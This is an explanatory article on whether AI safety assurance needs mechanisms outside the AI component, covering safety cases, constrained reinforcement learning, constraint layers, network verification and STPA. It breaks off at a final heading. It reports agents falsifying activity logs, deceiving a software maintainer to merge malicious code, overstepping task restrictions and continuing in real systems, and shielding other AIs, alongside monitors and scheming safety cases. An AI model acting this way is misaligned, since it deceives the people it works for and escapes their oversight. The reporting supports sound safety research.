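# Whether system-level AI safety assurance needs mechanisms outside the AI component

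## What is the difference between assuring an AI component and assuring a system?

Safety assurance is the branch of engineering concerned with justifying confidence that a system is safe. Before an airliner carries passengers, its makers must show a regulator why a given harm will occur no more often than a stated limit. Engineers have long done this for conventional software, whose workings they can inspect. Many systems now contain an AI component, such as a perception network in a car, a learned controller in a drone, or a language model in an office assistant. The behaviour of these components comes from training rather than a written design, and nobody can tell from the trained weights what they will do in every case. Engineers and AI researchers disagree about whether to build confidence in the component itself or to surround it with mechanisms that keep the system safe even when the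 component misbehaves.

One example is a small electric shuttle that carries a dozen passengers at low speed round a fixed loop in a city centre. A neural network uses camera images and laser scans to decide how the shuttle steers and when it slows. The network is the AI component. The system also includes the brakes, the software that carries commands to them, the attendant on board, and the operating company with its rules. *Low-Speed Collision Between Truck-Tractor and Autonomous Shuttle, Las Vegas, Nevada* (2019), an accident report by the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), describes a similar shuttle that ran in Las Vegas in 2017 and 2018. A truck hit it on its first day of carrying passengers. That shuttle followed a path its operators had mapped in advance; the steering network is added for this example.

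### Assurance, hazards and failures

The definitions of assurance come mostly from people who work on aircraft, reactors and railways. In *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective*, Bloomfield and Rushby (2024) call a system assured when there are good reasons to believe that it will never, or only very rarely, behave in certain harmful ways, and they want "rarely" expressed as a number. Assurance is the process of justifying that claim. On this view, making a network more reliable is welcome but isn't assurance, because it doesn't provide a bound on failures. *A Framework for the Assurance of AI-Enabled Systems* (2025), which draws on US defence policy, defines assurance more loosely, as grounds for sufficient confidence that a system will achieve its intended outcomes without unacceptable risks, within a defined scope. This definition covers usefulness as well as safety,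 and doesn't specify how much confidence is sufficient. The dispute over AI components is mainly about the first definition, which requires a bound.

Engineers set out the justification in an assurance case, called a safety case when the claim is about safety. It has a top claim, subclaims that support it, evidence at the bottom, and an argument linking each level to the one above. For the shuttle, the top claim might be that it will injure pedestrians no more often than an agreed rate. One subclaim would concern stopping distance, with brake tests as evidence. Another would be that something on board reliably detects people in the road, and the neural network makes this subclaim hard to support.

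A hazard is a circumstance with an unacceptable risk of leading to harm. Thomas (2013), in teaching slides on hazard analysis, defines it as a system state that will lead to a loss under a particular set of worst-case environmental conditions. A shuttle moving too fast to stop within its sensors' range is in a hazardous state even if nobody steps into its path.

Fault, error and failure also have fixed meanings. *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing* (Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues, 2004) defines a failure as an event in which a system's service departs from correct service. An error is the part of the system's state that may lead to a failure, and a fault is the cause of the error. Suppose the shuttle's training images contained no low flatbed trailers. That gap is the fault. The network then marks the space occupied by a trailer as free road, which is an error,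 and the shuttle drives into the trailer, which is a failure. If a second sensor had overruled the network in time, the error would not have led to a failure. The terms also depend on which system they describe. Missing the trailer is a failure of the network, but for the shuttle it is a fault in one of its parts.

In the cases so far, a part has gone wrong and the harm has spread from it. Bloomfield and Rushby call this a component failure. They distinguish it from a system failure, in which each component works as specified but the components interact in a way nobody anticipated. Nancy Leveson makes the same distinction in the *STPA Handbook*, a guide to System-Theoretic Process Analysis, a hazard-analysis method that looks for unsafe interactions as well as broken parts.

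The Las Vegas collision was harmless, but it comes close to a system failure. The truck was backing into an alley when the shuttle's sensors detected it at 45 metres and tracked it. The shuttle was programmed to stop 3 metres short of any obstacle, and it slowed and stopped at about that distance, with the attendant pressing the emergency button at the last moment. The truck driver had seen the shuttle, assumed it would stop a reasonable distance away, and kept reversing. The attendant could have sounded the horn from a hand-held controller, but the controller was in a closed compartment. Eleven seconds after the shuttle stopped, the truck's front tyre struck it. The NTSB named the driver's backing and his expectation about the shuttle as the probable cause, and the attendant's inability to take manual control as a contributing factor. The police cited the driver, so one person involved was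 at fault. Still, better evidence that the shuttle stopped when programmed to would not have prevented the collision. The operator responded by requiring attendants to take the controller out at the start of each trip.

Aviation provides stronger evidence. Bloomfield and Rushby's *Where AI Assurance Might Go Wrong* (2024) reports that no modern aircraft accident has come from a failure of verification, which checks a design and its implementation against the safety requirements. The failures were in validation, which checks whether those requirements cover the hazards. In the two fatal Boeing 737 MAX crashes, for example, nobody had properly addressed the danger from a single faulty sensor. However, this record comes from conventional software built at great expense, and it does not fully apply to AI. Bloomfield and Rushby consider present AI components unreliable enough to be a significant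 source of component failure. An engineer who puts one into a shuttle therefore has to address both component failures and gaps in the safety requirements.

### Why safety belongs to a system in a place

The US Federal Aviation Administration certifies aircraft, engines and propellers. It certifies software only as part of a specific function in a specific aircraft. Bloomfield and Rushby explain that this is because the hazards are all in the environment, so a safety claim about software alone has no hazard to refer to. For example, the risk posed by a steering network in a shuttle at 15 kilometres an hour is very different from the risk posed by the same network in a lorry on a motorway.

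Evidence about a component still matters. *Towards Quantification of Assurance for Learning-enabled Components* (2023) treats safety as largely meaningful only in a system context, but recognizes that component-level properties, such as a sensor's accuracy, are relevant to it. *Actionable Meta-Requirements for AI Robustness Auditing* (2026) similarly holds that a robust model does not establish a robust deployed system, since failures may also start in the data, the preprocessing, the output controls or the way people use the product. An auditor should therefore treat model tests as one part of the evidence about the system.

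Every such claim needs to state the conditions under which it holds. For vehicles, these conditions are called the operational design domain (ODD), and they cover factors such as place, weather, traffic and time for which engineers design the system. Nevada's licence for the Las Vegas shuttle resembles an ODD. It allowed urban streets but excluded complex urban environments, highways, residential areas and unpaved or unmarked roads. It permitted rain and darkness but not fog, snow or ice. The planners further restricted the shuttle to a fully mapped route with only right turns. An assurance case built on those conditions does not show that the same vehicle would be safe on an icy hill.

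The case also has to define the system. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026) asks case writers to state what is inside the assured boundary, what is environment and what is out of scope. In its example, the company RobotCorp assures an AI agent as RobotCorp has configured it and treats the supplier's base agent as part of the environment, which the case relies on but does not assure. Published cases can be less clear. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) discusses a Google DeepMind case that a model is unable to scheme, meaning to pursue hidden aims against its developers. The reviewers had no system model showing whether "AI model" meant only the language model or also its long-term memory, tools, guardrails and scaffold (the software that turns a model's outputs into plans and actions).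 Without knowing this, a reader cannot tell which safeguards the case already counts.

### What "outside the component" can mean

People who call for safety mechanisms outside the AI may mean outside the trained weights, outside the component's software process, or outside the organisation that built the component.

The easiest boundary to draw is at the weights. In *Defining AI Models and AI Systems*, Sun, Parker and colleagues (2026) reviewed hundreds of academic papers and more than 80 regulatory, standards and policy documents, and found that most distinguish poorly between models and systems. They propose that a model consists of trained parameters and architecture, while a system consists of the model plus other components, including an interface for inputs and outputs. Under these definitions, a filter that screens a chatbot's answers is outside the model, even if the same team wrote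 it and it runs on the same machine.

Running a check in a separate software process is a stronger requirement than keeping it outside the network's weights. An obstacle check that runs in the same program as the shuttle's network is outside the weights, but one crash can take down both. Engineers address this by partitioning the system, which means keeping the safety-critical part small and protecting it from everything else. In *AI Safety* (September 2026), Qinghua Lu, of the Australian research agency CSIRO, and the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio proposed a counterpart for language-model agents. Their monitor receives copies of the agent's actions through a one-way channel, writes nothing where the agent could read it, and reports by a separate path. An incident that year had given them reason for concern, because agents had learned to make an activity record show a command they had not run.

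"Outside the organisation" refers to who does the checking. Standards for critical systems call for varying degrees of technical and organisational independence between the people who develop a system and the people who verify it. A mechanism can be outside in one of the three senses but not in another. For example, a second company may supply a guard that runs inside the same process as the network, and a developer may build a fully separate emergency brake for its own shuttle.

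Location alone therefore does little to determine whether a safety function is external in the sense that matters for assurance. An external function must meet two conditions: engineers can assure it without trusting the AI component, and the component cannot alter or bypass it. An emergency brake for the shuttle fails the first condition if it relies on the network's list of obstacles, because a pedestrian whom the network misses is missing from the list as well. It fails the second if its signal passes through the computer that runs the network and that computer can hold the signal back. A brake with its own radar and its own line to the wheels could meet both conditions.

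In *Safe AI vs Safe use of AI*, Winther and Fredriksen (2025) arrive at similar conditions for an industrial plant where an AI takes over from an older controller, which stays on as a backup that a monitor can switch to. The engineers must show that the monitor detects trouble and hands over control before the system becomes unsafe, that the old controller can then keep it safe, and that neither the AI nor the monitor can make the old controller fail. They don't have to show that the AI behaves well, but the plant must change state slowly enough for the handover to work. If it changes too quickly, a mechanism that passes both tests for being external can still act too late.

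Lu and Bengio treat the assurance boundary as relative. The thing under assurance may be a bare model or an agent that already has its own scaffold and guardrails, and once engineers have assured that whole, it can become a component at the next level up. To the engineer who fits the shuttle's separate brake, the network is the component and the brake is external. The city buys the network and brake as one product, so at its level the brake is internal and the external mechanisms are the attendant, the control room and the terms of the licence. Avižienis and colleagues had already described each component as another system, but the idea matters more now that developers sell models with guardrails attached. Whether a system needs external safeguards has no definite answer until someone specifies what the safeguards would be external to. If the learned part is the fixed reference point, the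 two tests give the same result for a guardrail however the vendor packages it.

### Two perspectives and the spectrum between them

Bloomfield and Rushby call the two sides of the dispute the trustworthiness and dependability perspectives. People who take the trustworthiness perspective seek assurance for the AI component itself, through careful training, fine-tuning, internal guardrails and automated examination. Those who take the dependability perspective aim to trust the component as little as possible. They treat the AI as a part that will sometimes go wrong and surround it with layers of simpler guards, so that one layer can catch what another misses. Bloomfield and Rushby acknowledge that they argue from the dependability side and chose both labels themselves. In their own field, "trustworthiness" is a synonym for dependability.

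The positions differ in how much assurance credit the safety case takes for the AI, meaning how much of the top claim rests on the AI's own good behaviour. A pure trustworthiness case for the shuttle would take full credit for the network, and its evidence would be training data, test results and perhaps mathematical proofs about the network. A pure dependability case would take no credit for the network, on the premise that it might command full speed at any moment, and would rest on the separate brake, a speed limiter and the choice of route.

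The argument for the dependability end starts from the opacity of neural networks. High confidence in conventional software comes from knowing how it works, because testing alone cannot show that failures are rare enough. Developers lack this knowledge of a neural network because they arrive at its behaviour by experimenting on a finite set of examples, and Bloomfield and Rushby judge that the knowledge cannot be obtained at present. As a precedent, they cite engineers' long practice of using bought-in software of uncertain quality in critical systems by guarding it.

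This is not decisive, because a guard has to detect what is happening. For a vehicle in traffic, that usually means recognising other road users, which is hard to do without AI. If the shuttle's brake needs a second neural network to distinguish a pedestrian from a plastic bag, its safety case must rely partly on that network. Bloomfield and Rushby accept this, which is why they speak of a spectrum. They describe guards that use some AI and have simpler guards of their own, down to a last layer of conventional engineering. Lu and Bengio also combine the two approaches. They want a supervisory model trained to be a more honest predictor of harm, used alongside independent checks and controls on what the agent can access.

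Winther and Fredriksen draw a related contrast between "safe AI" and "safe use of AI". One of their worries is that requiring the AI itself to be safe means restricting it to what engineers can analyse, which sacrifices some of the ability that made it attractive. Where an independent safety function already exists, such as a reactor's separate shutdown system, an erratic AI becomes mostly a reliability problem because it triggers the shutdown too often. They still count safe AI as one way to achieve safe use.

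In *AI Assurance Needs a Systems Engineering Approach*, Bloomfield and Rushby (2025) argue that engineers should stop trying to align AI models and concentrate on using them safely. They also observe that developers do the opposite as AI takes over more of a system. A shuttle has plenty of conventional machinery to which engineers can add a guard. But when the system is an assistant that is little more than a language model in a wrapper, developers tend to look for safety inside the model because it makes up most of the system.

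## What can safety constraints built into the AI component guarantee?

A built-in constraint is a safety restriction that designers place in the AI component itself, through training, network structure, or a proof about the finished network. Some of these methods come with a mathematical proof, while others offer only a measured failure rate, so the credit an assurance case can take for them varies.

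### Why developers work inside the component

The AI component usually has more information than any check placed after it. The shuttle's network receives the whole camera image, which may show a child chasing a ball towards the kerb, while a separate radar brake receives only distances and speeds. Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues (2026) point out in *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* that information about uncertainty and meaning may disappear at each boundary between perception, planning and physical action. Similarly, a language model's internal activations (the numbers that pass from layer to layer) carry information that never reaches the text. Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Behavioural Assurance Cannot Verify the Safety Claims Governance Now Demands*, cite experiments in which linear probes, simple classifiers applied to these activations, caught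 95 to 99 per cent of deceptive responses while wrongly flagging 1 per cent of honest ones.

A component with richer information can avoid trouble early. The US National Academies' *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025) gives the example of a vehicle whose vision system cannot identify an object 100 metres ahead. The vehicle should slow down and move closer, which may allow the system to recognise the object. An emergency brake that triggers only when a collision is near would do nothing at that distance, and might later stop the vehicle so hard that standing passengers fall. In the Las Vegas collision, a component that recognised a reversing truck and anticipated its path might have stopped the vehicle well back from the alley instead of 3 metres from the truck.

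Some harms also have no simple external test. A speed limiter compares two numbers, but no such measurement shows whether medical advice is harmful or a message is deceptive. Lu and Bengio describe an evaluation by the UK's AI Security Institute in which an agent submitted malicious code to a real public software project. The agent invented online identities to support the change and sent misleading messages pressing the maintainer to accept it. A filter for forbidden commands would find little to block in those messages, but a model that reliably refused to deceive people would not have written them.

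### Constrained reinforcement learning

In reinforcement learning, a program tries actions, receives a numerical reward for the results, and adjusts its policy, the rule by which it chooses an action in each state. Designers can try to make the policy safe by subtracting a penalty from the reward whenever something bad happens. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives the example of subtracting 100 points for a collision. The trained policy may still lead to a collision if the expected reward elsewhere is larger, if the designers scaled the penalty badly, or if the learned estimates of future reward are wrong in unfamiliar states.

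Constrained reinforcement learning keeps the goal and the safety limit apart. At each step t the program receives a reward r(t) and, separately, a cost c(t), which measures harm or exposure to it. The designer also sets a limit d. Training then searches for a policy that solves this problem:

maximise E[r(1) + r(2) + …] subject to E[c(1) + c(2) + …] ≤ d

E is the expected value, the average over all the runs the policy could produce, weighted by their probability. Many versions also give less weight to later steps. The designer no longer has to decide how many points of reward a collision is worth, and can state d in meaningful units, such as seconds or collisions per trip.

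The constraint guarantees only an average. Suppose the cost for the shuttle is the number of seconds it spends too close to a pedestrian, and d is one second per trip. A policy that spends exactly one second too close on every trip satisfies the constraint, but so does one that spends none on 99 trips and 100 seconds on the hundredth, a trip no operator would accept. *Survey and Tutorial of Reinforcement Learning Methods in Process Systems Engineering* (2025) makes the same point about a chemical process with a maximum temperature, where the constraint keeps the expected cost of violations below a threshold over many runs but does not prohibit individual violations.

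A bound on the average cost also limits the probability of a high cost on a single trip. Since costs are never negative, the chance that a trip costs k or more is at most d divided by k, by Markov's inequality. If the cost is 1 for a trip with a collision and 0 otherwise, d is a ceiling on the probability of a collision. Bloomfield and Rushby require this form of claim for assurance, so a bound on an average can be the right kind of bound, but it is hard to make small enough. With d at one in a thousand and 50 trips a day, the constraint would permit a collision every 20 days on average. A public service needs a far smaller d, and collisions would then be so rare in the training data that the program could hardly estimate their cost.

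Researchers can also replace the average with a measure that gives more weight to bad runs. *Safe Langevin Soft Actor Critic* (2026) mentions conditional value at risk (CVaR), which averages only the worst runs, such as the worst 1 per cent. With that share, the shuttle policy with one terrible trip in a hundred scores 100 seconds and fails the limit. CVaR is still an average, though, so a single run can exceed it.

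Even the average holds only if the policy meets the constraint in the world where it will operate. *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) formulates the problem so that both reward and cost depend on the system's true dynamics, which the learner does not know. A policy trained in a simulator satisfies the limit for the simulated shuttle, but whether it does so for the real one depends on how closely the simulator's brakes, road surfaces and pedestrians match those of the city.

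Control engineers often want something stricter. Kushwaha and Biron (2025), in *A Review On Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Lyapunov and Barrier Functions*, call a system safe if no run that starts in a safe state ever enters an unsafe one. To achieve this, researchers train policies together with a certificate, a function of the system's state that shows the system cannot leave the set of safe states. External safety filters use similar mathematics. The open problems Kushwaha and Biron list include whether a certificate stays valid when a neural network only approximates it or when conditions differ from those in training. They think the main barrier to scaling up is systems with many state variables or with states that sensors only partly observe.

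### Constraint layers

Designers can also leave the training goal alone and restrict what the network is able to output. They add a final layer that has no trainable weights and moves any forbidden output to a nearby permitted one. If f(x) is the raw output for input x, and C(x) is the set of outputs permitted for that input, the layer returns

y = the point z in C(x) for which ‖z − f(x)‖ is smallest

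The double bars denote distance. This operation, called projection, leaves an already permitted output unchanged. In *Pinet* (2025), the output of the projection layer always lies in C(x) by design. A theorem in *CAffNet* (2026) shows that, under a stated assumption, the output satisfies constraints of the form A(x)y ≤ b(x) for any input. These constraints are linear inequalities on the output whose coefficients may change with the input.

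This guarantee covers every output, which makes it much stronger than a bound on an average. It doesn't depend on the training data, so it would hold even for a network that had learned nothing. The designers can also train the network with the layer in place, which lets it learn to perform well within the limits.

For example, a layer could cap the shuttle's speed so that it can always stop before the next obstacle. Ignoring reaction time, a vehicle that brakes at 2 metres per second squared from speed v needs v²/4 metres to stop. With D metres of free road ahead, the layer therefore permits speeds between zero and 2√D metres per second. At D = 4, the cap is 4 metres per second, or about 14 kilometres an hour. If the network outputs 6 metres per second, the layer reduces it to 4.

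The designers set the formula, but it depends on D, which the perception system estimates. Suppose the shuttle again mistakes the space under a flatbed trailer for free road and reports 4 metres when the trailer is 1 metre away. The layer then permits 4 metres per second when the safe cap is 2, and the shuttle hits the trailer even though every output satisfies its constraint. Limits that need no estimate of the surroundings avoid this problem. *Soft-Radial Projection for Constrained End-to-End Learning* (2026) distinguishes sets that stay fixed for all inputs, such as the range of an actuator, from sets that change with the input. Most rules about traffic belong to the second kind.

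The mathematics also limits which rules a layer can enforce. Many methods need the set of permitted outputs to be convex, meaning that the straight line between any two points in the set stays inside it. If a shuttle may pass a parked van on the left or right but may not hit it, the permitted set has a gap in the middle and is not convex. Nonlinear rules are harder still. *ENFORCE* (2025) identifies only two earlier methods that aim to enforce nonlinear equalities and inequalities involving both the input and the output of a network. And if no permitted output exists, because the trailer is already too close to avoid, projection cannot produce one.

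### Formal verification of networks

Verification tries to prove a property of a network without changing it, usually that every input in a given region produces an output in a given region. A proof covers every point in the input region, whereas tests only sample them.

The tools' method can be shown on a tiny network built from rectified linear units (ReLUs), which leave positive numbers unchanged and turn negative ones into zero. Suppose the network has one input x between −1 and 1, its output is ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x), and a verifier must determine whether that output can exceed 1.5. The verifier first computes the range of each unit. Both lie between 0 and 1, so their sum lies between 0 and 2, which is too loose a bound to rule out outputs above 1.5. The verifier then splits the input range at zero. On each half, one of the units is always zero, so the sum is at most 1, which proves that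 the output cannot exceed 1.5. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports that the best tools also bound and split, but with tighter linear bounds and with graphics processors for speed.

The historical example is ACAS Xu, a set of 45 networks that issue turn advisories to help aircraft avoid collisions. Each has 300 neurons, five inputs that describe the state of the aircraft, and one output for each of five possible advisories. Verification typically checks whether a network could give a certain advisory for any combination of distances, angles and speeds within stated ranges. In the original 2017 work, individual runs took from seconds to days, and some never finished. Ladner and colleagues report that by 2026 three tools settled all 186 combinations of network and property with a limit of 116 seconds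 for each, proving the property in 139 cases and finding counterexamples in the other 47. A counterexample is also useful because it gives the designers an exact input on which their network violates the property.

The field is growing quickly. In 2025, according to Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025), in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, eight teams competed on 25 benchmarks. A year later there were thirteen tools and 30 benchmarks. The networks range widely in size, and a large network on the list is not necessarily one that the tools can handle:

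- The ACAS Xu networks have about 13,000 parameters each, and the tools settle every question about them.
- Two image classifiers for the CIFAR-100 dataset have 2.5 and 3.8 million parameters. The best tool settled 160 of 200 questions about them, after the organisers of that benchmark had removed the easiest ones.
- VGG-16, an older image classifier with 138 million parameters, is the largest network. Some of its questions concern changes to a single pixel.
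- Two vision transformers have only 68,000 and 76,000 parameters. Their designers cut them down to two and three layers because transformers are hard to verify, and the networks classify only about 60 per cent of images correctly.

Language models are also transformers, but they are many thousands of times larger than those two. The National Academies concluded in 2025 that formal methods do not scale to large, deep networks and that engineers must therefore rely on testing. The 2026 results are more encouraging for some networks with a few million parameters, but they give no reason to expect proofs about a whole language model soon.

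The properties are also modest. A common one is local robustness, which means that small changes to an image do not alter the network's answer. Ladner and colleagues report an ordinary accuracy of 84 per cent on small colour photographs for one network trained to make such proofs easier. Its certified accuracy, which counts only the images where a verifier can also prove that no permitted change causes an error, was 66 per cent when each colour value could change by up to 2 steps out of 255. With 8 steps, another network of the same design had an ordinary accuracy of 57 per cent and a certified accuracy of 35 per cent. Another benchmark concerns a robot's camera that moves by about a hundredth of a millimetre. These results are sound, but they cover narrow regions, and rain exposes a shuttle to much larger changes.

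Engineers cannot directly prove that a network responds correctly to every image of a car, because nobody has a formula for "an image of a car". They can instead train a second network that generates images from a few numbers, and verify the two together. Ladner and colleagues describe such a benchmark for a controller that taxis an aircraft. Its inputs are the aircraft's distance from the centre line, its heading error, and two numbers that represent variations in the surroundings. A proof covers only the images that the generator can produce for those inputs, so it may not cover a real runway with a puddle.

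Verification can extend beyond the network to the physical system it controls. Zheng and colleagues cite a case study of an emergency braking system in which researchers verified a learned controller together with a model of the vehicle. The result applies to the vehicle's behaviour, which is much closer to what a safety case needs, but it assumes that the vehicle model is right. For small systems, such proofs can cover the whole bounded state space. One 2026 benchmark includes this task for twelve small networks that serve as safety certificates for control systems with two to six state variables. Three tools settled all twelve cases, proving six and refuting six.

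The guarantee also depends on the verifier's arithmetic and code. Verification algorithms often assume exact arithmetic, but computers round numbers, which can move an input very close to the boundary to the other side. Verifiers also have bugs. In the 2026 competition, eight of the thirteen tools gave at least one incorrect result or failed to supply a valid counterexample, although a single unfinished tool accounted for most of these cases. Ladner and colleagues want future tools to output proofs that a separate program can check.

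### Safety training of language models

Developers rely on training when a model is too large to verify. They show the model examples of good behaviour and then adjust it using ratings from people or other models, so that it refuses dangerous requests, follows its instructions and respects stated limits. Training works for situations that no formula describes, and a trained model can apply what it has learned to cases that nobody listed. Lu and Bengio discuss misconfigured security tests, disclosed by Anthropic in 2026, in which Claude models gained access to real organisations' systems. One older model carried on after recognising that its target was probably real, while a newer one stopped when it reached the same conclusion. The contrast is encouraging, but two cases cannot show that better training made the difference.

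Training of this kind comes with no proof that the model will behave safely. Developers can count the model's failures in chosen situations, and the count can be high when the situations are hard. *Position* (Li, Feng and Sun, 2026) presents ControlBench, a test of 900 tasks in six categories of risk, such as running unauthorised commands or searching a company's internal systems. Each task gives an agent an objective and an explicit restriction, and the agent fails if it continues towards the restricted outcome. An agent built on GPT-5.2, an OpenAI model since replaced by newer ones, failed on 63 per cent of all tasks and 93 per cent of those involving searches of internal systems. In many failures, the agent acknowledged the restriction and added some cautious language, but kept working towards the restricted outcome.

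The 63 per cent failure rate comes from tasks that the researchers generated with jailbreaks (prompts designed to defeat a model's training) and kept because they contained a conflict between the objective and the restriction. Ordinary office work would produce far fewer failures. Still, the result means that whenever an adversary may be present or a task may conflict with a rule, an assurance case cannot assume that the model will obey. A failure rate also needs a description of the situations in which it was measured, since the same model could fail on 1 per cent of friendly requests and 63 per cent of hostile ones.

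A measured rate can support some safety claims but not others. Seth and Sankarapu accept behavioural tests as adequate for narrow claims, such as a bound on bias or on a specified kind of robustness. They reject them as proof that a model has no hidden objective, because a model that conceals one during testing produces the same results as a model without one. Evidence from the model's internal activations may eventually help, but Seth and Sankarapu do not think the techniques are mature enough to rule out a hidden objective on their own.

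### Guaranteed-safe AI and Scientist AI

Two research programmes seek stronger guarantees. David Dalrymple, Yoshua Bengio and other researchers proposed the first, guaranteed-safe AI, in 2024. It would extend to AI in general the kind of argument that engineers now make for emergency braking systems. The designers would supply a world model, which mathematically describes how the AI's actions affect its surroundings, and a safety specification, which states which effects are acceptable. A verifier would then produce a proof, or a bound on the probability of harm, that anyone could check. If this worked, it would provide the numerical claim that assurance requires, and the claim would hold however capable the AI was. The world model is the hardest part to build. Engineers can describe a braking car with a few equations, but a system that gives medical advice or writes software affects people,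 whose reactions nobody can yet model as accurately.

Scientist AI instead starts with the model's motives. Its central component is the Predictor, a model that estimates how likely events are and what an action would lead to, but has no goals of its own to pursue in the world. A separate scaffold receives the goal and proposes actions, and the Predictor's estimates help determine whether each action may go ahead. In an example from Lu and Bengio, the scaffold proposes installing a software patch. The Predictor estimates the chances that the patch will repair the flaw, interrupt an essential service or introduce a new weakness, and the surrounding software compares these estimates with preset thresholds.

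The main safety argument rests on how developers train the Predictor, a method Lu and Bengio call consequence-invariant training. The Predictor's score depends on how well it estimates what the evidence supports, never on the effects of its answers. For example, a forecast doesn't score higher because it frightens people into buying a product. If the training works as intended, the Predictor has no incentive to manipulate people, hide information or gain influence. Ordinary training on outcomes gives no such assurance, because deception may be a good way to achieve the outcome.

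Developers also label the training text with its source and context. For example, if a company states that its product is safe, the data records that the company said so on a certain date. The Predictor must then infer separately whether the product is safe. This labelling is meant to stop the model from learning the aims and biases of the people who wrote the text. Bengio and Lu think that imitation of human drives may explain some misbehaviour in current models, such as breaking safety rules to protect another AI.

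This would be a valuable property, and no filter added afterwards could supply it. But it concerns incentives, and an honest Predictor can still be wrong. If it has seen too little evidence about a certain kind of patch, it may greatly underestimate the risk of an outage. The scaffold that proposes the actions does pursue a goal, so its proposals need checking even when the Predictor is honest. Lu and Bengio also present design requirements rather than measured results.

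### What every guarantee depends on

Each of these guarantees holds only for a given specification and range of inputs, and only if the system's picture of the world is correct. The methods differ mainly in which of the three is weakest. A constraint layer works for all inputs but relies on a state estimate and a hand-written rule. A proof of local robustness needs no model of traffic but covers only a tiny fraction of possible images. Safety training uses examples and ratings as its specification, so it needs no formula. The National Academies observe that data can never cover every combination of inputs, so a specification made of data is always incomplete. Safety then depends on the network behaving sensibly on inputs the examples don't cover.

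A proof about the component cannot establish that these conditions hold. Zheng and colleagues say verification results hold for specified input sets and model assumptions, which engineers must then relate to the whole system. For the shuttle's speed layer, the assurance case would need subclaims that the stopping formula fits the brakes on a wet road, that the reported free distance is rarely too long, and that the shuttle stays on the streets where engineers measured both. The theorem about the layer proves that the network cannot command a speed above the cap, but the evidence for these three subclaims has to come from brake tests, sensor trials and how the operator runs the route.

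## Which gaps remain when the component does what it was specified to do?

Suppose the shuttle's network meets its specification on every input, braking for every object it is specified to brake for and never commanding a speed above the cap. The shuttle could still injure someone. Slides from INCOSE, the International Council on Systems Engineering, define safety as the absence of losses and distinguish it from reliability. A door sensor that often stops the shuttle from leaving for no reason is unreliable but not unsafe, and a network can be unsafe even when it does exactly what its designers specified.

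### How a correct component can still lead to harm

The specification may omit a hazard. Suppose the shuttle's loop crosses a tram line, and nobody has written a rule about where the shuttle may stop. A pedestrian steps out just beyond the crossing, and the network stops the shuttle on the rails as a tram approaches. A proof that the network meets its specification would not reveal the missing rule, because a verifier checks only the properties people give it.

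Wrong information can also make an otherwise correct decision dangerous. Thomas (2024), in *STPA Introduction*, gives the example of a spacecraft whose legs vibrated as they unfolded for landing. The computer received a false touchdown signal and disabled the thruster, which would have been the right action after a real landing. INCOSE describes an accident of this kind in which the engines shut down 40 metres above the surface. In other cases the information never arrives, as when a parked van hides a child from the shuttle's cameras.

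Two parts can each work correctly and still be unsafe together. Suppose the shuttle's door controller opens the doors whenever the speed falls to zero, which suits every stop on the route. When the network halts the shuttle in a traffic lane for a fallen branch, the doors open into traffic. The *STPA Primer* calls such events component interaction accidents. Bloomfield and Rushby, who call them system failures, give the Three Mile Island nuclear accident and the explosion of the Ariane 5 rocket as examples, though a component fault may also have played a part. They say engineers often miss these interactions because they draw the system's boundary too narrowly, around the machine and its immediate users, and leave out the wider organisation.

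Things can also go wrong after the network has produced a correct output. The network may command full braking when a leak has drained the brake fluid, or an attacker may replace the command before it reaches the wheels. Delay alone can also be dangerous, because at 4 metres per second the shuttle needs 4 metres to stop, and a half-second delay in the message adds another 2 metres.

Finally, the system or its surroundings may change after approval. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* cites two conventional software failures in which ordinary controls let through a single harmful change. In 2012, the trading firm Knight Capital deployed faulty code that sent more than four million orders to the market in 45 minutes, costing the firm over $460 million. In 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows computers.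 The surroundings can also change while the software stays the same. If the city moves a bus stop on the shuttle's loop, people will start crossing the road at a place the engineers never studied.

### How engineers look for the gaps

System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), described in Leveson and Thomas's *STPA Handbook*, is one way to find these gaps before an accident. Older hazard analysis methods grew out of reliability theory and mostly trace harm to parts that fail. STPA treats a system as a set of control loops, in which a controller (a person or a program) sends control actions to a process and receives feedback about it. The controller uses the feedback to form a process model, which is its representation of the process's state, and a control algorithm uses this model to select the next action. The spacecraft's computer applied a reasonable algorithm to an incorrect process model.

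The analysis has four steps. In the first, analysts agree on the losses they want to prevent, the hazards that could lead to them, and the boundary of the system. For the shuttle, one loss is an injury to a pedestrian, and one hazard is that the shuttle is too close to a person to stop in time.

Next, they draw the control structure. The shuttle's network controls the brakes and receives feedback from the sensors. The attendant can override the network, the control room instructs the attendant, and the company writes rules for both. The city oversees the company and sets the terms of the licence. All these people belong in the diagram because their decisions affect whether the shuttle stops.

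In the third step, the analysts take each control action and consider four ways in which it could be unsafe. For the network's command to apply the brakes, these are:

- **Not given when needed:** the network does not brake although a person is in the shuttle's path.
- **Given when it causes a hazard:** the network brakes hard on a clear road, and standing passengers fall.
- **Given at the wrong time or in the wrong order:** the network brakes only once the person is too close for the shuttle to stop.
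- **Given for the wrong duration:** the network releases the brakes while the person is still in front of the shuttle.

In the fourth step, the analysts look for loss scenarios, which explain how each unsafe action could come about. For example, the shuttle may brake too late because the network recognised a person late, which is a fault in the component. But mud on the laser scanner may have hidden the person, or the network may have used a stopping distance measured on dry asphalt when the road was wet. The analysts also consider cases where the network gives a correct command but the shuttle does not follow it, perhaps because the brakes are worn or the attendant's hand-held controller is overriding the command. The brakes may be worn because managers postponed an inspection to keep the service running. Each scenario leads to a requirement, which may apply to the network, the scanner,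 the brakes or the managers.

The results of STPA depend on how thorough the analysts are. In *STPA Step 4 Building Scenarios*, Thomas (2025) proposes a more formal procedure for the last step, partly because new practitioners get stuck there and partly so that reviewers can find missing scenarios. A formal procedure helps, but no one can prove that the list of hazards is complete.

### Loss of control and the missing system model

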